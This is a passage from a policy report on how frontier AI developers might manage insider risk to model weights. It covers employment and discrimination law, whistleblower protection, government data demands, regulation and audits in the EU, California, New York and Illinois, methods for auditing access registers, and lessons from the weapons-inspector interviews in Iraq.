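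But ICRAA doesn't ban such checks. Its main duties apply to reports from outside agencies, not to a company's own analysis of its access logs. An employer that already suspects an employee of wrongdoing can commission a report without first notifying her or getting her permission. Just Security proposes that the government keep the intelligence and send the company only a recommendation, in which case the company would have no detailed file to hand over.

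The right to a copy also protects the company from bad information. Suppose a database matches a candidate named Wang Wei to another man of that name on the payroll of a Chinese military university. If the candidate sees the report, he can clear this up in minutes. If he doesn't, the developer may turn away a good engineer and never learn that the match was wrong. Just Security therefore suggests a much smaller change than Lyons does, in which Congress would override only the procedural requirements that cause the difficulty, and only for defined sensitive AI posts.

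### Citizenship and national origin

Export law makes employers ask whether staff are foreign persons, but federal employment law penalises them if they use the answer too broadly. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when they hire, recruit or dismiss people. It protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most people who recently became permanent residents. Export law treats these same groups as American. An employer may discriminate where a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but it cannot justify going further as a precaution.

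The Justice Department has settled several cases with employers that misread the export rules:

| Employer and year | What the department said it did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clifford Chance, 2018 | Kept non-citizens and dual citizens off a document review involving weapons data | $132,000 |
| Honda Aircraft, 2019 | Advertised jobs only to citizens and, in some cases, permanent residents | $44,626 |
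| General Motors, 2023 | Demanded foreign passports from newly hired permanent residents | $365,000 |

General Motors combined its check on whether a new employee could work in the country with its check on whether she needed an export licence. An AI developer could easily do the same, since both checks involve immigration papers. It should finish the work check first, then ask the export question separately and only of people whose jobs involve controlled material.

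These penalties are tiny for a large company, and enforcement depends on who runs the department. In August 2023 it sued SpaceX for allegedly turning away refugees and people granted asylum because of a mistaken view of export law, and in February 2025 it dropped the case. The statute hasn't changed, so a developer that took the dropped case as permission to do the same could be sued under a later administration.

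Engineers on temporary visas don't have the same protection against citizenship discrimination, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act protects them from discrimination by national origin. A company can keep a visa holder away from material she needs a licence to access, but it can't bar engineers from a project that needs no licence because they are Chinese. The licence requirement that shut out Anthropic's foreign staff in June 2026 ended after 18 days, and a company would have needed a different justification to keep such a restriction after that.

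A travel rule can discriminate without mentioning nationality. Suppose 300 of the invented developer's 2,000 staff with sensitive access have close family in China, and 70 per cent of them visit each year, compared with 2 per cent of the other staff. A rule that flags any trip to China would flag 210 people with close family there and 34 others. People with close family in China would be 15 per cent of the staff with sensitive access but 86 per cent of those flagged. Under Title VII, an employer may have to show that a rule with such an effect is necessary for the job. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give cases based on such effects low priority, but employees can still bring them.

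### The right to leave

Under Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, everyone is free to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The restriction must also respect the covenant's other rights, including equal treatment.

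The UN committee that interprets the covenant reads the security exception narrowly. In 1999 it said that a restriction must be the least intrusive measure that would work and proportionate to the interest it protects. It said a state fails this test if it stops someone from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, an example that closely fits AI researchers.

The European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning in Bartik v Russia in 2006. Russia had refused a travel passport to a man who had worked on secret rocket technology. The court noted that he could pass on what he knew in many ways without going abroad or meeting anyone, so keeping him in the country did little to protect the secrets. The argument is at least as strong for an AI researcher, who can disclose a training method by video call.

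A government could argue that a researcher is easier to question, recruit or coerce in a foreign country than over a monitored connection. That argument supports briefly delaying a particular trip when officials have specific evidence of danger. It gives much less support to an open-ended list of people who need permission to travel, and still less to extending the list to their husbands and children, as China reportedly has. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to leave any country. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States ratified it in 1992, on terms that prevent people from relying on it directly in American courts.

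The covenant binds states, so a developer that refuses a holiday request doesn't itself break Article 12. The employee can resign and go, but that freedom is weaker if her visa depends on her job, because quitting may mean leaving the country for good. A company that wants its travel rule to remain a condition of access should let her move to a less sensitive post at the same pay.

### What earlier investigations did to scientists

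No one has published a study of how travel reporting affects staff at AI developers. The nearest evidence comes from American investigations of scientists with ties to China, which were far more threatening than a request to report travel. They show how people may react when they believe that officials judge them by their origins.

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to counter economic espionage. It charged about two dozen academics, most of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*, and formally ended the programme on 23 February 2022. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, after 371 days. *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026) recounts that a court acquitted Anming Hu when prosecutors couldn't show that he had misled NASA. In *The China Initiative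 must end*, Thorp (2022), the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote that the programme had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets passing to China. That opinion piece was about universities, but the initiative also covered companies, where theft of trade secrets is a more obvious danger.

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent in tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a summary of the study by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports that 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. Of those with federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Among those avoiding grants, 84 per cent cited fear of legal liability for a mistake on a form, a reason that bears directly on travel reports.

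These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-American scientists as a whole. Worried people have more reason to answer such a survey, and Xie and colleagues acknowledged in their preprint *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) that sampling bias could exaggerate the harm. Two of the researchers also chaired the research committee of an advocacy group for Asian American scholars, as Asian American Scholar Forum's *Report on Climate of Fear Among Asian-Origin Scientists and Researchers Published* (2023) discloses. Of the respondents, 89 per cent still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

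The same study used published papers to count scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. The number rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, including a 75 per cent increase after the initiative began. If that increase compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018, so departures had already grown by two thirds before the initiative could have had much effect. China was also spending heavily to attract scientists, and the pandemic began between 2018 and 2021. The initiative may well have sped up the departures, but these counts can't show by how much.

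Two other studies handle this problem better by comparing scientists who had worked with colleagues in China to those who had worked only with colleagues in other countries. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a pandemic, should not change the difference between them.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined the investigations into undisclosed foreign funding that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began in 2018. The study compared 35,140 life scientists who had Chinese collaborators with 78,086 who did not. After 2018, the first group's output in biomedical journals fell by only about 2 per cent relative to the second group's, but citations to that work fell by about 10 per cent. The gap began to appear in 2019, before the pandemic. Scientists said in interviews that they had become reluctant to start projects with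 Chinese partners and had moved to other topics, though the switch set them back somewhat.

By July 2021, disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists. The group with Chinese collaborators was about 164 times as large, so most of the people whose work suffered had never been under investigation. This is the most useful finding for a developer because it suggests that a few badly handled cases could change how hundreds of colleagues behave.

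Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, extended the comparison to engineering, computing and the physical sciences. They matched 6,926 scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who hadn't. After 2019 the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 8 per cent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Scientists who switched topics generally lost less money, but switching did not significantly protect those of Asian descent, and in the most sensitive fields it was associated with larger losses.

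Their preprint doesn't show whether funders rejected these scientists or the scientists stopped applying. Someone who left a university for an AI company might also count as having stopped publishing. Still, the two comparisons use different data and point in the same direction, which makes it hard to dismiss the survey as only a record of feelings.

Lawyers who defend such scientists say the climate has since worsened. In January 2026 the House of Representatives dropped an attempt to order the initiative revived. But *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that immigration lawyers and activists said in June that the government was again targeting Chinese researchers. One of them, the former federal prosecutor Robert Fisher, said most of the new investigations hadn't led to charges. Another said officials now preferred civil enforcement because it attracts less attention, according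 to NextShark's *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*. If they are right, a count of prosecutions will understate the pressure on researchers.

AI companies are more exposed to this kind of reaction than most employers. Just Security cites the estimate that about 70 per cent of leading American AI researchers were born or educated abroad, and the think tank MacroPolo's finding that 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degrees in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Conference authors aren't the same group as the staff of Anthropic or OpenAI, and the companies don't publish their own figures. But if even one in ten of the invented developer's 300 most sensitive staff left because of how it used their travel reports, it would lose 30 people who know its methods, some of whom might join the rivals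 it was worried about.

### Using the logs to find a whistleblower

An access log shows who opened a document, and so who might have passed it to a regulator. Suppose a memo about a failed safety test reaches the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels. The log lists 40 people who opened it, and travel reports show three of them went to Belgium that month. The company combined the two sets of records to catch spies, but it has now used them to narrow a list of possible whistleblowers from 40 to three.

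In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the writer of an anonymous letter about a colleague he had recruited, and the bank's security team helped. British regulators fined him about £640,000 in 2018, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million.

Several laws protect AI staff who report problems:

- The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.
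- California's labour code forbids retaliation against employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or to a manager with power to deal with it.
- California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff responsible for managing the gravest safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.
- A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to it.
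- The EU's whistleblower directive forbids retaliation, and once a whistleblower shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected.

Most of these laws apply after the company has punished someone. They do little to stop a manager from searching the log, working out who spoke and leaving her off the next project. They also give weak protection to someone who tells a journalist about a practice that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 protects only a particular group of employees, so an ordinary engineer who finds a problem may have to rely on the general labour code.

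The company needs to be able to investigate leaks, because a spy might claim to be a whistleblower. To protect real whistleblowers, it can require a written reason for every search of a named person's records and let a lawyer outside the security team refuse the search. It can also forbid searches meant to find out who contacted a regulator. The system should log every search, so that a board member can later see, for example, that somebody looked up the 40 readers of a memo the day after it leaked.

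### When a government wants the list

In an SEC filing on 26 October 2026, before a planned sale of shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI policy could lead to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" (Rahman, 2026, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*). Few companies have described such a risk. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to drop limits on some military uses of its models. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court.

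Securities filings list possible risks, and companies have legal reasons to make the list long. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* points out that Anthropic's filing doesn't show that the government has acted against anyone's visa. The warning matters here because a developer's own records would let the government target employees' visas more precisely.

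The government already knows whom a company has sponsored. Its data show that 219 Anthropic beneficiaries were approved for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, though some may have left or changed status. The immigration service can't tell from these data who can copy the weights or run the next training job, but the access register records this, and the travel reports show who is abroad. Visa holders are most vulnerable while abroad, because officials can stop them from returning without having to remove them from the country.

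Foreign workers who lose their jobs currently have up to 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country, but Rahman reports that the administration has proposed ending that period. Without it, a company that wrongly dismisses a visa holder over a security alert could force her to leave before anyone hears her appeal.

According to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the same filing warned that immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep highly qualified staff. In September 2025 the administration imposed a $100,000 fee on certain H-1B petitions. A federal judge in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026, and court orders still block its collection while the government appeals. The administration has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265. A developer that adds intrusive travel rules to these obstacles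 may lose candidates who would have accepted either burden alone.

A company can't promise to resist a valid subpoena, and it may commit a crime if it deletes records once it expects one. But it can decide in advance to keep fewer records. If it deletes itineraries three months after each trip and keeps nationality documents apart from the access register, there will be no ready-made list to demand. It can also require a court order or other binding legal demand before it gives anything to an agency, and tell the affected staff whenever the law allows. Export law requires it to keep some records for years, and it should keep only those that long.

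### The security case, and what each safeguard costs

Lyons argues for stronger checks. He describes Chinese espionage as a system that rewards everyone who takes part, and says American companies treat it as a compliance issue. American Superconductor, which makes wind-turbine software, lost over a billion dollars in market value after its largest customer, the Chinese firm Sinovel, recruited one of its employees to hand over source code. The company's workforce fell from more than 900 to under 300. The Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, by his count, and accounting rules let most losses go unreported.

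Frontier AI companies now attract the same attention. Former White House official Frank Cilluffo told a congressional hearing in July that these companies are where China's intelligence service would be looking today (Defense One, 2026). In a Hudson Institute piece, Feith argues that the United States has to redesign its counterintelligence for the AI age.

These points support strict rules. A stolen model can't be recovered, and the damage may fall on people far outside the company. A foreign agent will look for employees the rules don't cover, so every exemption helps him. The rules should also take account of family ties, because threatening an employee's parents is one of the most effective tools a foreign state has. On this view, preventing theft matters more than sparing employees some embarrassment over their holiday plans.

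The argument is strongest for a few posts and quickly becomes much weaker beyond them. An agent who recruits a receptionist still has to get to the weights, and the developer protects those better by removing her building access at night than by reading her itineraries. Lyons's own first example also weakens the case for screening by nationality, since the engineer who sold American Superconductor's code was a Serb working in Austria. *Countering Insider Theft of National Security Technology* (2025), a paper by the American intelligence industry group INSA, likewise lists government and commercial employees, contractors and academics among the targets, along with foreign visa holders.

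Most of the safeguards would cost the security team very little:

| Safeguard | What security loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting private travel reports only from sensitive posts | Trips by people with nothing sensitive to lose | Very low |
| Deleting itineraries after three months | Some patterns across old trips | Low |
| Telling staff that logs exist and who reads them | Almost nothing, and it may deter some people | Very low |
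| Requiring a second person to approve searches of a named employee | Perhaps an hour, and the team can suspend the account first | Low |
| Allowing an appeal while access stays suspended | Reviewers' time | Low |
| Publishing the exact thresholds for alerts | A thief can stay just below them | High |
| Showing candidates the full counterintelligence file | Sources and methods, and a warning to a real agent | High |
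| Ignoring foreign family and financial ties altogether | Early signs that someone is under pressure | High for weight custodians, low for most others |

Deleting Ding's old travel itineraries would not have harmed Google in his case, because they would have added little to its records of his uploads. A developer can therefore delete travel reports much sooner than technical logs.

A partial version of a burdensome safeguard often keeps most of the benefit. A company can tell a rejected candidate that the concern is an undisclosed payment from abroad, without saying how it knows, and let an independent reviewer with access to the full file hear her answer. She may still be unable to rebut evidence she hasn't seen. This is unfair, and a developer should accept it only for the few posts where approving the wrong person could lead to the theft of model weights.

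Family ties need the most care. Lyons himself says that Chinese nationals are often the first victims of this system, coerced through the law, their families and exit bans, and he wants the government to protect those who report the pressure. An employer can offer protection more easily. If a custodian tells the security team that an official has visited her parents, the company can move her to other work on full pay, help her find a lawyer and, if she agrees, put her in touch with the authorities.

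## Showing regulators, auditors and treaty partners that it works

Suppose the invented developer tells a regulator that 30 people can copy its model weights. That matches its access register, but the security team found 37 accounts when it first checked the storage system. A regulator who receives only the company's statement can't find out about the other seven. She needs to see the storage system's list of accounts, or hear from an auditor who has seen it.

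### What the law lets outsiders ask for

The main current rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in laws passed by California, New York and Illinois. All four address insiders, but none of their rules on insiders or internal use mentions staff travel.

| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
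| Insiders | Named permissions, background checks and integrity tests | A published account of how the company protects unreleased weights from internal parties | As in California | As in California |
| Internal use of models | Described in a report on each model | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months | Covered in the company's published framework | Risk summaries to the state, normally every three months |
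| Outside audit | External security reviews if the company lacks the expertise | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Five days | 15 days, if the theft leads to death or injury | 72 hours for a critical safety incident | 72 hours, if the theft leads to death or injury |

The European code is the most specific. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* calls for a registry of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, with an alert if someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage. The company must explicitly authorise each person and program that has access to the weights, and check those permissions at least every six months. It must run background checks on employees and contractors who have this access or could reasonably get it, including through the systems that control permissions. The chapter also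 lists "periodic personnel integrity testing" but doesn't define it.

Six months is a long time between checks, because an unapproved account would stay open for three months on average, far longer than a thief needs to copy the weights.

A developer can replace any of the listed measures if it explains how the alternative meets the same objective. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), Kodama and Chen's guide for AI companies' staff, explains that a developer can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign have to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report covers their security measures, how those compare with standards such as RAND's 2024 report, and any outside security reviews. Companies can redact the report only where national security law requires it.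 The AI Office therefore learns how a company controls access, but the code doesn't require companies to say how many people have access.

California, New York and Illinois leave more to the company because their laws set no minimum standard for securing unreleased weights. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure those weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same duty in New York, and Illinois uses the same wording.

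In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The state could fine a company that promises weekly permission checks and misses one, but it would have little to enforce against a company that promises "appropriate" checks. The law therefore gives developers' lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

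California and Illinois also require companies to report unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an engineer stole weights the way Linwei Ding stole documents, and nobody was hurt, the company would not have to report the theft under those provisions. The European code would give it five days to report the theft, whether or not anyone was hurt.

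### The Illinois audits

Illinois goes significantly further than the other states by requiring an outside audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

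The auditor can see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require her to read them on its premises and may stop her from taking notes or making copies. She must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. She could test the access register as part of that assessment, though the act doesn't require it.

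The auditor checks the company mainly against its own framework, so a developer that follows weak rules could get a good report. The state may also see less than the auditor, because the company sends the authorities a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The company also publishes a redacted copy with a summary, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits. In Europe, the regulator gets the company's own report nearly unredacted, but often no one independent has checked it.

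Illinois also requires each large developer to file a statement from January 2027, in which a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. The statement will not tell the state who can copy the developer's models.

### Requests and promises since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned how developers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and others concerned copyright and training data. "Human" risks presumably include insiders, but the published accounts of the requests don't mention access registers or travel.

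It is also unclear how many companies received the security questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 received the copyright requests alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure for the copyright and security requests together. A later agency report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not announced any breach of the law, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

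The Commission can also interview employees during an investigation, as Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports. If a company's poor security violates the AI Act, the Commission can fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, so it has much more reason to answer the Commission carefully than it has with California's regulators.

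But the AI Office needs people who can judge the answers. It added 38 staff as enforcement began. The experts who led drafting of the security chapter had recommended enlarging the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, even though they expected the strictest rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors could still be useful if the companies let them test live systems, but a company could also keep its promise by hiring someone to read its policies.

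Illinois will let a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state's if the federal regime requires audits that are at least as strict. A voluntary accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it wouldn't require audits.

### Auditing the register

No settled procedure exists for such an audit. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their paper ranked developing a procedure seventh among their priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI developers, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. The five checks below could be a starting point for the invented developer.

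The auditor first gets a list of every active access permission from the company's systems. She then picks 60 at random and checks each against the register. In this example, all 60 match an approval that hasn't expired.

If a random sample of 60 grants contains no errors, the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that less than about 5 per cent of all grants are wrong. If the error rate were 5 per cent, each draw would have a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and the chance of drawing 60 correct grants in a row would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6 per cent. A higher error rate would make a clean sample even less likely. The register could still contain errors, and if the company has 2,000 grants, as many as 100 could be wrong.

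For a sample with no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, she would need 299 correct grants in a row. One error among the 60 would raise it to nearly 8 per cent.

A 5 per cent error rate might be tolerable among accounts that can only query a model, but not among those that can copy the weights. So few accounts can copy the weights that the auditor should check them all and sample only the rest. She also has to take her list of accounts from the live systems. If she started from the register's 30 names, she could find every entry correct and still miss a former employee whose account nobody closed.

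### Leavers, trips and exercises

The auditor next measures how fast access ends when someone leaves. She compares the departure time in human resources records with the time the person's last account, key, laptop or software agent stopped working. By this measure, Google did not cut Ding off until the day after the tip, because his laptop still worked until then.

When reporting how quickly a developer removes access from people who leave, the auditor should give the slowest case and the number that missed the deadline, because an average can hide long delays. Suppose 40 people with sensitive access left last year. If 38 lost that access within an hour and two kept a working key for a month, the median would still be under an hour.

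An auditor can check travel reporting by comparing the company's own bookings with the reports its staff filed. If the company booked 50 foreign trips for people who must report them, and 46 have a report, the reporting rate is 92 per cent. She should then check the access log for those 46 trips to see whether the company suspended each traveller's sensitive access on the right days. If the company collects a report but leaves the account open, it has taken private information from the traveller for almost no protection.

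This comparison covers only trips the company paid for. It would miss private holidays and would have missed Ding's one-way ticket to Beijing, because there was no company booking to check. The auditor could find more trips by asking for staff's bank or airline records, but that would be far more intrusive than the travel rule she is checking. It is better for her to report that she can't measure compliance for private trips.

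An exercise tests whether people act on the records. The company tells its staff the month of the exercise but not the day. A volunteer custodian then signs in through a foreign network, with no trip recorded, and copies a harmless file that the systems treat as model weights. The auditor records when the alert fires, when an analyst reads it and when someone suspends the account.

Announcing the exercise makes the security team more alert than usual, so the times are a best case, but a slow time, such as nine hours, is still an important finding. A secret exercise would give a more realistic time, but it could lead the company to interrogate a real employee or call the police about a crime that never happened. The European code's "integrity testing" might include secret tests of staff, and a company that uses them should first agree limits with a lawyer and any works council.

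The last check is whether the alerts fall unfairly on particular groups. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 people with sensitive access are foreign persons, and the alerts for one year come out as follows:

| | American staff and others not classed as foreign | Foreign persons |
|---|---|---|
| People with sensitive access | 1,500 | 500 |
| People flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Later cleared | 29 | 29 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 1.9% | 5.8% |

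The company could truthfully say that it flagged the same number of people in each group, even though an innocent foreign employee was three times as likely to face an alert. That difference doesn't prove bias, since foreign staff may travel more and so trigger more travel rules. The auditor should compare people with similar jobs and numbers of trips. She should also compare how long each group's suspensions lasted, because a company can flag two groups equally and still take longer to clear one.

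She needs each person's citizenship for this, but the security analysts don't need it. Human resources can match the two lists and give her the totals. She should break the foreign group down by nationality only where the numbers are large enough to keep individuals from being identified.

### Publishing totals without names

A company can tell the public a good deal without identifying its custodians. It could publish the number of people at each level of access, the share of sampled access grants that were wrong, the longest time it took to remove someone's access after they left, and how many alerts ended with the person suspended or cleared.

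Exact numbers can still identify people. If the company reports 30 weight custodians in March and 31 in June, and one well-known engineer joined the team in May, a foreign intelligence service can reasonably guess that the engineer is the new custodian. If the report lists two alerts about Iranian staff and the company employs two Iranians, anyone who knows them can tell whom it flagged. Publishing ranges, such as 25 to 50 custodians, and merging any group of fewer than ten people into a larger one largely solves this. The company can give the regulator the exact figures in confidence.

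A company might also change its register before an audit. To guard against this, it could give the regulator a digital fingerprint of the register every month, which is a short code calculated from the file and a long random number. Changing any entry changes the code, but the regulator can't work out the names from it. If an auditor later asks for the March register, she can recalculate the code to check that she has the original. This would reveal later changes, but not errors that were already in the register in March.

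Totals also leave out many of the facts that determine the danger. A count of 30 people who can copy the weights may omit a backup service, a coding agent that takes requests from 40 others, and a contractor whose employer keeps its own list. It also doesn't show whether copying requires two people's approval, or whether all 30 report to one manager who could order two of them to approve it. A fall in the number of alerts might mean that staff have become more careful or that someone has raised the alert threshold. The auditor should publish the definitions with the figures and say when the definitions change.

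### Who may use an unreleased model

Regulators have a separate reason to ask about internal models, since staff may use one for months before anyone outside knows it exists. Laws in California and Illinois partly address this by requiring summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both states keep the summaries out of public records and limit which officials can read them.

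The company can satisfy that duty with a summary that omits how many people use the model. Delaney and colleagues propose giving regulators approximate headcounts in a confidential annex, which would provide this missing information. The company could add the figures to its quarterly summary with little extra work, since a good register already contains them.

Changes over time would be more informative than any single figure. If the number of people who can use a model version without safety filters rises from 50 to 400 in a quarter, the regulator could ask who approved the increase and what the new users do. It could also ask who oversees a model that only three executives can use.

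The main objection is that every new file about a company's most capable models gives thieves another target. A table of headcounts carries little risk, and an inspector can read more detailed records at the company's premises. The Illinois act already lets companies require auditors to do this.

Disclosure also depends on the company recognising that it has something to disclose. A team may treat a new training run as an experiment and delay any risk assessment, so there is no summary to send. A rule that starts the reporting duty when the first employee gains access would be harder to avoid.

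### Checking a treaty through people

A treaty partner has less reason than a regulator to trust the company, because the company's own government may be helping it cheat. Researchers have therefore studied what foreign inspectors could learn from staff.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in 2025. The agreement would limit the computing power used to train models and ban research that could get round the limit. To check the research ban, an international agency could interview people who had worked on banned subjects or close to them. It could also monitor their employment and whereabouts, and place its own auditors inside the riskiest organisations. The draft also relies on whistleblowers.

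This goes much further than current laws, none of which requires information on where researchers are. It also serves a different purpose from a company's travel report. The company wants to know that a researcher is in Singapore so that it can protect her account, whereas the agency would want to know whether twenty former model developers had all moved to the same remote town. That could be a useful clue to a secret project. But the agency could often find such a pattern from people's employers and home cities alone, without recording their holidays.

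*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on using thousands of advanced chips to train and run AI models. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think these overlapping checks could eventually let states verify an agreement, but warn that much of the technology hasn't been built or tested, and that the system would need protection against abuse.

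The value of several methods depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose each of the three methods that rely on people has a 50 per cent chance of missing a secret project. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 12.5 per cent of the time. But a government that coaches the witnesses, frightens the whistleblowers and chooses who meets the inspectors could defeat all three at once, and the chance of missing the project might stay close to 50 per cent. The chip monitors would then matter more, because threatening a researcher's family doesn't change how much computing a data centre has done.

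Chip monitors are good at finding a large training run but poor at finding three people working out a better training method on ordinary computers. For a ban on research, people may be the only source of evidence.

Any such scheme also needs a list of people worth interviewing. The treaty agency holding that list would employ staff from many countries, some of whom may also work for their own governments. MIRI's draft would have the agency keep sensitive information as confidential as possible, but researchers would still have to trust every official with access to it.

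### Interviewing Iraq's weapons scientists

The longest experience with interviews of this kind comes from Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors spent most of the 1990s questioning the scientists who had worked on them.

Iraqi officials at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In September 1991 inspectors in Baghdad found documents showing that it existed, along with records of its staff. Iraqi guards then held the team in a car park for four days to stop it leaving with the papers. The documents gave the inspectors the names of people to ask for and facts to check their answers against.

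Iraq's account of its biological weapons changed in a similar way. Iraq denied producing any germs for weapons until July 1995. By then inspectors had traced imports of many tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. It still denied filling weapons with the germs. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads and gave the inspectors a huge collection of documents. In both cases officials changed their accounts after inspectors had obtained contradictory evidence, or after Iraq expected that they would.

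When inspections resumed in November 2002, the Security Council gave the inspectors stronger rights. They could demand the names of everyone who had worked on the programmes, interview people without an Iraqi official present, and take them and their families abroad for interviews. In January 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had provided about 400 names for the chemical, biological and missile programmes. Earlier inspectors had known of more than 3,500. Comparing the two lists showed how incomplete Iraq's was, even without interviews.

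By 7 March the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Blix said it was hard to rule out pressure on anyone interviewed inside Iraq and planned to request interviews abroad. The United States and its allies invaded before any of the interviews abroad took place.

Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and held no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in 2003. Many of the scientists who denied having weapons in 2003 had therefore been telling the truth, but inspectors could not reliably distinguish their denials from the false ones of 1991 through interviews alone. One scientist, Mahdi Obeidi, however, had buried plans and parts for uranium centrifuges in his garden. They stayed there for about twelve years, through repeated inspections, until he handed them over after the invasion.

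### How far the comparison holds

The AI auditor can borrow several methods from the inspections in Iraq. She should choose whom to interview from the live access list, not from names that the company offers. Company lawyers and managers should stay out of the interviews, for the same reason that Iraqi officials should have. She can ask each of four custodians separately who approved the last copy of the weights, then compare their answers with the log. If the answers match each other but not the log, either the custodians were coached or the log is faulty.

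In other ways, interviews might work better at an AI company. Its researchers change employers often, talk to friends at rival laboratories and can usually resign without risking their lives. A project that needs hundreds of them is hard to hide, because any one of them could reveal it. Intimidation would be a far smaller problem for European investigators questioning staff in Paris than it was for Blix's team in Baghdad.

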